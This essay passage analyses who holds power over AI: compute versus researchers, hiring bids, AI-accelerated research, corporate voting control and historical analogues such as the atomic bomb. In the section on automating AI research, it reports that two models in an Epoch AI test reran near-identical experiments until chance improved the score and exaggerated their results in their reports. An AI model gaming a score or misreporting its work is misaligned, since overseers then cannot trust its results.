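In these figures, the 85% share for computing power includes the influence of the people who obtained the computers, so people's contribution is more than the remaining 15%. If Altman's gift for selling brought OpenAI billions of dollars that another head would not have raised, his influence is counted in the share for computing power. So is the judgement of the researchers who first argued that larger models would be worth the money.

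The comparison by Mertens and colleagues may hardly reflect the most influential idea, the transformer. Nearly every model in their data uses it, so it can't explain why one model scores higher than another. Their measure of company skill, on the other hand, counts too much, because it includes things a company borrowed. Microsoft ranked as the most efficient developer, with 60 times the efficiency of small developers, but its Phi series of small models learned partly from text that OpenAI's models had generated.

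The figures do allow a rough calculation of what an idea was worth in time. The compute behind notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so growth alone would make up for a missing factor F in

years = ln F / ln 4.1

A method that doubles efficiency therefore saves about six months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved efficiency about 7-fold, which equals 17 months, while Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 352-fold equals a little over four years. These would be the delays if nobody had ever found the transformer or a substitute. The transformer had eight authors and built on earlier work that several groups knew, so removing any one author would surely have caused a much shorter delay. But worse models might also have made investors unwilling to pay for such rapid growth in compute, which would have lengthened the delay.

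The finding that two changes account for most of the gain means that a few discoveries mattered far more than the rest, but it is weaker support for the individual approach than it first appears. Both changes help mainly at large scale, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that such improvements may look unimpressive in small experiments. To recognise one, a researcher needs a great deal of computing power, or a manager willing to allocate it. Whoever controls a company's chips therefore has influence because of their position.

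How long an idea benefits its owner depends on how fast it spreads. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that better methods are available to all developers, but notes that a leading company may keep some secret. As long as shared progress does not stop completely, the paper's long-run results still hold, and secrecy would prolong a lead without making it permanent.

### The hiring contest of 2025

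Judging by what they pay, AI companies seem to think that progress depends on particular people. In June 2025 Meta invested 14.3 billion dollars in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new AI laboratory. Altman said on a podcast that month that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars, and that none of his best people had accepted. Over the summer Meta recruited more than a dozen prominent researchers, several from OpenAI. They included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the laboratory's chief scientist, and Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's models team. Press reports put Pang's pay package at more than 200 million dollars. A few recruits left within weeks, and two of them returned to OpenAI.

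The results so far are mixed. Meta's last major model before the hiring, Llama 4, disappointed many users. The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared in April 2026 and was much better, though Meta did not publish its weights as it had with Llama. But the models that Mantell and Stewart listed at or near the top of Epoch AI's index in October 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta had also lost its old position among open-weight developers, since Raschka rated Amazon the best American one in December.

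Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the new staff. OpenAI's case is at least as informative, because it lost several of the people Meta valued most and still shared first place on the index a year later. Its remaining researchers and new recruits evidently did well enough without them, although OpenAI might have done better if they had stayed.

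High pay does not prove that a person is irreplaceable, because in an auction the price depends on what the bidders stand to win from each other. Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth 10 billion dollars, and each has a 50% chance of winning it. Whichever hires a certain researcher will raise its chance to 55%, leaving the other with 45%. Each company should then be willing to pay up to

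(0.55 − 0.45) × 10 billion = 1 billion dollars

Half of this sum is the value of gaining the researcher, and the other half is the value of keeping the researcher away from the rival. The researcher may affect only who sells the product, not when it appears or how good it is. If only one company were bidding, the same researcher would earn little more than in their previous job.

Pay also depends on the resources a person works with. Someone who makes $2 billion worth of chips 5% more productive is worth $100 million to the owner, even if the next-best candidate would have managed 4%. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier made a similar argument about chief executives in 2008. They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive of a large American company with the most talented one would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, yet the most talented earned several times as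 much as the 250th.

The offers are still evidence that Meta's managers thought talent was scarce, and they knew more about the work than most outsiders do. But they were also far behind and in a hurry, and when bidders have to guess what someone is worth, the one who overestimates most tends to win.

### Whether AI makes researchers more or less important

Much of the older evidence comes from a time when people did nearly all the research. Anthropic said in a securities filing reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In September, it had estimated from ratings by its own models that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

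More code does not mean equally faster research. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and now goes 45 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45) = 1.96

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, considered such bottlenecks when he analysed earlier figures from Anthropic. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could not have risen 45-fold either. Much of the extra code must therefore serve purposes that were not previously worth an engineer's time, such as testing ideas that are unlikely to succeed.

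METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI assistance affected research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, close to what the bottleneck calculation allows. Estimates of the overall pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so readers can't fully check the estimate.

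In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the assessment to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic itself said that it might cross it imminently.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could invent a training method without help. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to improve on. For comparison, Epoch AI used a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method, which apparently reused older ideas, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models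 repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports exaggerated what they had done.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still did not match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of. This was one task, and models are improving quickly. Still, Owen and Bye and METR can both be right, since an assistant that can't be trusted to invent a method alone may greatly speed up people who choose the ideas and check the results.

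AI that automates research work makes some people easier to replace and others more influential. An engineer whose main skill was writing code quickly now competes with software that every colleague can use. A researcher who chooses which ideas to test may direct ten times as many experiments as before, so the quality of their judgement matters more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and names computing power as a possible constraint. If chips limit the number of experiments, much of the influence will again go to whoever allocates the chips. If AI learns to choose experiments well, even the researchers' judgement will be easier to replace.

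### Credit for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The first version was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and the community that maintains the language certified it the next day. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

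Mathematicians without such a model had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. If Alpöge's guidance was also necessary, removing either him or Claude would have prevented the proof, so each gets full credit under the replacement test. Shapley values avoid this double counting by splitting the credit equally between them.

But the division changes if either has a substitute. If ten mathematicians could have guided Claude equally well, the model's Shapley value would rise to 10/11, or 91%, and each mathematician would get less than 1%. If instead Alpöge was the only person who could have done it, but a second company had an equally good model, he would get two thirds and each model one sixth. Under the replacement test, he would get full credit in the second case, but in the first he would get credit only for whatever time the next mathematician would have needed.

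Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth. It would help to know how many other mathematicians tried the problem with the same model and as much computing time, and how far they got. If outsiders could not get the same access, part of Alpöge's contribution came from his position at Anthropic, and another mathematician in that position might have made it too. Anthropic's contribution is no easier to divide among individuals, since thousands of people built, paid for or supplied the model.

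If many mathematicians could guide such a system but only a few companies can build one, the mathematicians depend on those companies' managers for access, whether or not the managers could follow the proof.

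## Surveys and indices: attempts to list who holds power over AI

The managers who allocate chips and decide who may use a model work in companies that other people own, fund and supply, which raises the question of who can overrule whom. American sociologists and political scientists argued over a similar question in the 1950s and 1960s, when they disagreed about how to find out who ran a city or a country. People who list the powerful in AI today mostly use methods from that dispute.

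### The dispute over who runs a city

To find out who held power in Atlanta, the sociologist Floyd Hunter collected more than 175 names from civic groups, business organisations and newspaper editors for *Community Power Structure* (1953). A panel of judges cut the list to 40, and Hunter then asked people on it to choose the top leaders among themselves. Most of the 40 ran companies or banks, and few worked in government. He concluded that a small circle of businessmen settled the important questions before the city's officials acted on them. Critics such as the political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that Hunter had assumed his conclusion, since someone asked for ten powerful people will name ten whether or not a small group runs the city.

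In *The Power Elite* (1956), C. Wright Mills looked at positions rather than reputations. He studied the people at the top of the largest American corporations, the federal government and the armed forces, and argued that they had similar backgrounds and moved easily between the three. He thought they would lose their power if they lost their positions, and wrote that "power is not of a man". Offices and shareholdings are easier to check than reputations, but they show only who could have made a decision, not who made it.

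For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl traced decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who got proposals adopted and who blocked them. Different people prevailed on each issue, and hardly anyone except the mayor was influential on more than one.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that Dahl could see power only when people openly disagreed about a decision. People also have power if they can keep an issue from coming up. Bachrach and Baratz imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting and then keeps quiet, perhaps because he fears his colleagues will think him disloyal. Since he says nothing, the minutes would show no dispute or winner.

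Decisions that never happen are hard to observe, but Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) studied them by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, both with dirty air. East Chicago passed pollution controls in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary's officials held back because they expected U.S. Steel, which had founded the town, to object, although the company said little about the matter. In the same way, employees at an AI company might never propose delaying a product because they assume the head of the company would refuse.

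The findings tend to depend on the method. In *Substance and Artifact* (1966), John Walton reviewed 33 studies of 55 communities. Researchers who asked about reputations tended to find a pyramid with a few people at the top, while those who traced decisions tended to find factions or shifting coalitions. Differences between the cities can't explain all of this pattern, because some researchers got different results in the same city. Kent Jennings traced decisions in Atlanta and found power more widely spread than Hunter had. William Domhoff reexamined the New Haven case and concluded that businessmen and Yale University had shaped the redevelopment plans before the mayor adopted them.

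### Reputations in AI

Lists of influential people in AI rely on reputation. For its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, in 2023, *Time* asked industry leaders and other experts for nominations, much as Hunter did. The editors chose the number 100, so the length of the list isn't evidence of how many people control the industry.

Insiders' statements are similar evidence. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a podcast interview of 23 August in which Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, leaving nobody else with a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also worried that AI could escape human control, but thought that people who were very frightened of this might give up liberty for safety and so bring about the concentration he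 feared. Wheatley took that as a reference to Amodei, who has argued for more government regulation.

Altman knows more than almost anyone about how AI companies make decisions, but he also runs one of the handful of companies in question, and his argument counts against his main rival's policies. He was describing a possible future, so his remarks are better evidence of what insiders think could happen than of how concentrated control already is.

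In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) asked twelve decision makers from universities, governments, companies and civil society in North America and Europe about their own power. Each gave 53 answers to a questionnaire written for their role. They rated how much they influenced their institution's governance, how many people a new idea of theirs would reach, and how closely interest groups scrutinised them. They also said whether they helped to write the institution's rules and whether they could have an informal coffee with a superior who could make major changes. The "levers" in the title are 13 channels of influence, including regulators, professional norms and important conferences.

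The abstract promises twelve fictional personas, but the paper contains ten. Each is a disguised portrait of one respondent, with that person's real answers.

According to Mackenzie and colleagues, most respondents felt able to change their organisations, even in a large religious congregation and a national senate. The congregation's rabbi moved services online within days when the pandemic began. But the senator reports little influence over the people he works with, as does a policymaker at an AI research institute, and a university researcher's influence doesn't extend beyond the department. A public servant in AI policy, who attends government meetings as an observer, insisted on anonymity but also said that the public could get in touch.

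Mackenzie and colleagues chose these people for their considerable power over how institutions use AI, but several of the portraits are hard to reconcile with that description. None of the ten appears to run a frontier developer, so the study is more informative about how organisations adopt AI than about which systems developers build or release. Senior people tended to feel more powerful, but some respondents with much less power felt about as able to change things. Asking people how powerful they are is therefore a poor way to rank them. Mackenzie and colleagues did not try to rank anyone, and they warn that their findings may not generalise.

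### Who can remove the head of an AI company

Company documents provide firmer evidence. In most companies shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who holds more than half the votes can replace any director who opposes him.

Mark Zuckerberg is in that position at Meta. He owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk is probably in the same position at SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, names Musk as chief executive. SpaceX had earlier reported to the US communications regulator that he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The merger and share sale changed those figures, but he almost certainly kept a majority of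 the votes.

At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes, but neither has a majority alone. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has very few votes. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Pichai.

OpenAI adopted its present structure in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove all the directors of the company that builds and sells the models. Altman sits on the foundation's board but has only one vote.

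Anthropic's structure is the most elaborate. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of shares in the plan Anthropic filed in October. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. The Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9%, however many the public buys. The Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no votes except where the law requires them.

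Dario Amodei can't keep his job by his own votes. He needs at least three of the other six founders, because if most of the seven can't agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. Even with a majority, the founders elect only the minority of directors whom the trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its members influence a model's release mainly by choosing directors.

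| Company | Chief executive | Who elects the directors | Can others outvote the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | No |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | Musk | Almost certainly not |
| Alphabet (Google) | Sundar Pichai | Page and Brin, if they agree | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The trust elects most and the founders normally elect the rest | Yes |

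Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, the three men VandeHei used to explain the AI industry, can all be fired, as Altman briefly was in 2023. The comparison between company founders and rulers without a legislature fits Zuckerberg and Musk much better. Anyone asking whose personal character is least constrained would start with those two.

Reputation and position can also differ within a company. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic still considers it fair to call Mann a co-founder, though he has no part in the founders' controlling vote. A reader who knew the company's history but not its voting terms would count him among the people in charge.

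### Why a share of votes is not a share of power

By Lichtenberg's figures, Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the vote but own about 10% of the company. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund, which implies a total of nearly 17 billion shares.

Even the voting figures understate the difference. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed imagining that voters join a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and measuring a voter's power as the fraction of orders in which that voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If three voters hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two make a majority, so the second to join is decisive. Each voter is second in a third of the orders, so the one with 2% has as much power as each of the others.

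At Anthropic, a coalition wins an ordinary vote only if it includes the founders' share. That share has a power of 1 and the public has a power of 0, although the public holds 49.9% of the votes. If each of the seven founders has one vote and four make a majority, each has 1/7 of the founders' power.

That fraction could rise. The special share lasts until the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, any two could direct a majority of the company's votes.

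The calculation treats every combination of voters as equally likely, which is wrong if some people nearly always agree. Two of the seven, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. If they always voted together, they would need only two more founders' votes. The voting terms alone don't show how often they do.

### Money and computing power

Authority over a company gives more power over AI if the company has chips and money. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO.

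Nobody publishes a complete record of who owns the world's AI chips, so planned spending has to serve as a rough guide to shares of computing power. In February 2026 Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 to 185 billion and Meta $115 to 135 billion, much of it in data centres. Amazon planned to spend the most, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, is much less known for his views on AI than Altman.

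Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in its filing, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is nearly four times the cash it had in October plus the money from the share sale:

800 / (131 + 81.3) = 3.8

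These commitments give Anthropic's managers control over an enormous amount of computing power but also limit what the managers can do with it. A company head who wanted to pause sales for a year would still owe rent on the computing power, unless the contracts allow Anthropic to cancel, and the founders' votes, which protect them from shareholders, would not protect them from creditors.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that analysts should look at the whole chain of chips, cloud services, data, models and access to customers. Several competing models may run on one company's cloud or one supplier's chips, so customers can have a wide choice of products while power over the infrastructure stays concentrated. He says large technology firms exercise "private governance" when their contracts and technical choices set conditions that the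 people affected can't easily negotiate. He worries most when a service is important and hard to replace, and its owner makes opaque decisions that nobody can get reviewed.

Amazon and Google illustrate Marciniak's point, since they supply Anthropic with computing power but have almost no votes there. Either could hurt Anthropic by withholding chips, though it would lose sales and its own stake would fall in value. A table of voting rights leaves this influence out. Marciniak's article is a narrative review with no measure of concentration, so it explains how suppliers could have power but not how much they have.

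### The AI Power Disparity Index

Votes, dollars and reputations come in different units. In 2025 a group of academics proposed the AI Power Disparity Index, which would put them into a common framework. The framework starts from Dahl's 1957 paper and describes the power of one actor, A, over another, B, in four main dimensions:

- **Bases** are the resources A can draw on, such as money, data, computing power or legal authority.
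- **Means** are the ways A uses them, such as passing a law or paying for research.
- **Scope** is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- **Degree** is how much A changes the probability of each of those actions.

The academics also want to record what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up by complying or refusing. Suppose a company would release a model with probability 0.9, and a new licensing law lowers this to 0.3. The base of the government's power is its legal authority, the means is the licence, the scope includes the release, and the degree is the drop in probability, 0.6.

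The proposal describes power by group, beginning with four: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. Each has some power over each of the other three, which gives 12 relationships. According to the proposal, the largest disparities are between technology companies and everyone else, because cheaper hardware, private investment and more capable models have all added to the companies' resources. An index with one entry for all technology companies would not distinguish Zuckerberg's position from Pichai's, though the proposal allows for dividing the groups further.

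To choose the indicators, the academics recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The first round would be an open discussion of whether such an index makes sense. Later rounds would settle which groups to include, what to measure and where to find the data, continuing until the answers stopped changing. The organisers would find experts partly by asking the first recruits to suggest others, then add people from neglected groups to correct the balance. Anonymity matters because the experts have power over each other too, and a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a company executive face to face.

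The index is only a design so far. The academics are following a ten-step handbook for building indices and have taken the first step, the theoretical framework, but they have not scored anyone.

The academics acknowledge that combining the dimensions will be difficult. Suppose that experts give a company 9 for bases and 3 for degree, and a government 5 and 6. With equal weights, the company comes first, by 6 to 5.5. If degree counts twice as much as bases, the government comes first, by 5.7 to 5. The ranking depends on the choice of weights, which no observation can settle. The academics propose to publish the separate dimensions alongside any total, which would let readers see how the weights affect the ranking.

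The design also has the weakness that Bachrach and Baratz found in Dahl's work. The design covers power that one actor exercises over another, and leaves the ability to keep issues off the agenda as a possible extension. Such an index would probably have missed U.S. Steel's influence in Gary. Because experts would choose the indicators, their opinions about who is powerful could also influence the results, as Hunter's informants influenced his.

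### Starting from a decision

In *Framing AI strategy*, Stein-Perlman (2023) looks for ways to make AI development go better. He usually identifies the relevant actors, works out what they could and should do, and then looks for ways to get them to do it. He also suggests starting from decisions, by asking which are important and possible to influence. An analyst of power using this second approach would choose a decision before listing any names.

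A general ranking of power over AI would give a chip supplier one position, even though its power varies from one decision to another. When a company is about to publish a model's weights, the supplier has little influence because the training is over. The chief executive has to approve the release, the directors could stop it by dismissing the chief executive, and a government might be able to forbid it. A year earlier, when the company was deciding whether to train the model, the supplier could have prevented the training by selling the chips to someone else.

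This approach resembles Dahl's, and an analyst using it could also overlook choices that nobody raises. Stein-Perlman partly avoids the problem by listing actions that AI companies can take, such as publishing research, coordinating with rivals or allowing outside audits. An analyst can then ask why a company has never taken some of them.

Even a careful list of this kind covers only part of the replacement test. It can show who had the authority and resources to make a decision, but not whether someone else in the same position would have decided differently. When Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in 2026, after years of publishing its Llama models, nobody could have outvoted Zuckerberg. Another head of Meta might still have done the same with such an expensive model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep the weights of their best models private, although their chief executives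 have far less control over their boards. This suggests that commercial pressure might have led most of Zuckerberg's possible replacements to the same choice. But competition doesn't always have this effect, since Wheatley notes that nearly all the major Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights.

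## Historical comparison: how governments, firms and scientists handled earlier technologies

Past cases can suggest how people in power will behave, whoever they are. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by people worried about it.

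He set out an argument for hope, whose structure he credited to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk:

1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI. New ideas often need years of small adjustments, and performance in fields such as vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly.
2. Leaders who see the signals will probably take safety measures. They acted on the risk from asteroids and spend heavily on climate change, and AI would threaten them personally.
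3. Leaders who take safety measures will handle AI adequately. They can find good advice by looking for marks of expertise such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems may help to solve safety problems, and countries can overcome arms races.

Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument and said that Shulman might not endorse its details either. He put the chance that no visible signals would come at more than 10%. He also objected that elites often fail to act effectively even with plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably be insufficient. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, his own answer was "probably not".

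Because each step depends on the one before, the probabilities multiply. Suppose that signals come with probability 0.9, that leaders who see them take measures with probability 0.9, and that the measures are adequate with probability 0.5. The chance that all three happen is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.41

In this invented example, most of the doubt comes from the third step. That step is also the hardest to check against history, because records show what precautions people took more clearly than whether those precautions would have been enough.

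Muehlhauser asked readers for past events that resembled AI risk in important ways. His own suggestions were nuclear weapons, climate change, recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, asteroids, cyberterrorism, the Spanish flu, the 2008 financial crisis and large wars.

### Veblen's engineers

The argument for hope assumes that political and business leaders will still be in charge. But in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the economist Thorstein Veblen predicted that engineers could take control of American industry from financiers, because only engineers understood the machinery and industry would stop if they refused to run it.

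In *The New New Thing* (1999), Michael Lewis describes how the engineer Jim Clark founded the computer maker Silicon Graphics but lost control of it to Ed McCracken, a professional manager whom the investors on the board supported. Over the next six years the workforce grew from 200 to more than 6,000 and the share price rose from three dollars to more than thirty, so the investors had little reason to want the engineers back in charge.

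Veblen based his argument on what engineers could do if they acted together, but they had no record of doing so. Like star scientists, they were easier to replace one at a time than all together, and an engineer who walked out alone lost his salary and achieved nothing. Veblen saw the problem, since he called engineers "a harmless and docile sort" and thought their employers kept them comfortable. Anyone who expects researchers to control AI because nobody else understands it needs to explain why they would act together when the engineers did not. Zuckerberg is a programmer who controls a large AI company, but his control comes from his shareholder votes rather than his technical knowledge.

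### The atomic bomb

All five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop an atomic bomb, and *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) treats their efforts as something of a natural experiment. Someone who knew nothing about the physicists could have predicted that great powers at war would investigate such a weapon, but it would have been harder to predict that only the United States would finish one before the war ended.

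Leo Szilard, to whom Amodei has compared himself, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could set off another nucleus, and the energy would multiply. Szilard knew of no material that behaved this way. He patented the idea in secret and gave the patent to the British navy, with almost no effect. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934. In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all recognised the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, so by then the idea would have spread without Szilard.

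Szilard had more influence on what physicists published. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he tried to keep research on chain reactions out of the journals so that Germany would not learn of it. Fermi's group at Columbia University delayed its papers, and leading physicists in Britain and Denmark agreed to help. Joliot, in Paris, refused. In April 1939 his group published an estimate that each split nucleus released between three and four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction to grow. Scientists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done so for the same reason.

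Joliot's likely replacements might well have refused too. His group believed in open science, feared that rivals would publish first and needed credit for discoveries to raise money. Fermi had similar instincts and had answered Szilard's first appeal with "Nuts!" The plan needed every laboratory's agreement, so one refusal was enough to end it. Szilard's lack of authority also hurt the plan. He had no job, and Weart thinks the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

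Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940, after Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a nuclear reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result and Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist at Columbia, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists did publish accurate figures and the Germans apparently didn't notice. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises research by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project on average, though this may not have mattered because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

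By the summer of 1940, secrecy no longer depended on Szilard. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed the problem with him at length, set up a committee to screen American papers on fission, and journal editors agreed to cooperate. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Germany was defeating France at the time, which probably changed more minds than Szilard could have.

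Szilard's most famous act was sending a letter with Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Roosevelt then set up a small committee to coordinate uranium research. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said another part of the government would probably have formed a similar committee anyway. He doubted that the letter affected when the United States built the bomb.

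The turning point came from Britain. In 1941 a British government committee's MAUD report concluded that a bomb was feasible. The report was sent to Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, but he filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had responded and told Lawrence about the results. The American programme had spent 15 million dollars in its first three years. It spent 1.8 billion in the next three, and at its peak it employed about one American in every thousand.

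Scholars agree on most of these events but disagree about the roles individuals played. Wellerstein told Grace that Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, was probably the most important single person in starting the project, because nobody else had the power and the will to turn a small investigation into a bomb programme. Ord lists Bush among those who held the project back. Both may be right about different periods, since Bush pushed hard for the programme only after the British evidence had convinced him.

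Ord names 16 people with large effects on the bomb's development or use, but he admits that the list is subjective and favours those whose actions happened to matter. The list also includes little about who would have taken their places. Briggs, who kept the report from the scientists for five months, is the clearest candidate for someone whose replacement would have acted differently, because an ordinary official would presumably have passed it on. If his delay held up the whole project by five months, the first test could have taken place in February 1945, while Germany was still fighting, instead of in July. The delay may therefore have affected where the United States used the bomb.

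Several people also tried to prevent an arms race. Bohr wanted to bring in the Soviet Union as a partner, and Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea. In September 1945 Bush warned President Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear plants and that the United States give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It abstained when the commission voted that December, and the plan failed.

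The group approach explains this case well, because most of the people who could have replaced the negotiators would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, before Baruch was involved, and hardly any American president would have given up the bombs without inspections. A more flexible negotiator might have kept the talks going for longer, since Baruch had insisted that no country should be able to veto punishments for violations.

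### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the new DNA into living bacteria next, but decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. The following year Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms, and scientists at the conference where he spoke voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. Pollack changed what Berg did, but he may have had less effect on whether biologists confronted the problem, because Boyer's method alarmed people as soon as they heard about it.

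In July 1974 a committee of the academy, chaired by Berg, called for a voluntary pause in some of these experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed it. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes the meeting that followed in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 people attended, mostly scientists, with company representatives, officials and 16 journalists present. They agreed to resume the research with precautions matched to each experiment's danger, and to put off the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

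Berg got what Szilard had been refused in 1939, in large part because of his position. He spoke for an official committee whose members were leading figures in the field, while Szilard had been an unemployed refugee. The academy could probably have found another eminent biologist to chair the committee, though, so Berg's power came largely from the office. It also helped that no war was coming, that many scientists feared the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves, and that the pause set each laboratory back only a few months.

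Asilomar is weak evidence that scientists can control a serious danger, because the danger it addressed turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, but it isn't clear that the scientists would have stopped for good if the experiments had looked moderately risky and nobody could prove they were. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. In the same years, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to make weapons with the new techniques.

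Biologists at Asilomar were also responding to experiments they could already do. Acting much earlier seems rare. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the research group AI Impacts spent 10 to 20 hours on 20 leads about people who had tried to deal with a problem at least a decade ahead, and found none as clearly prescient as Szilard. This supports the claim, made in the argument for hope, that leaders act only after visible signals.

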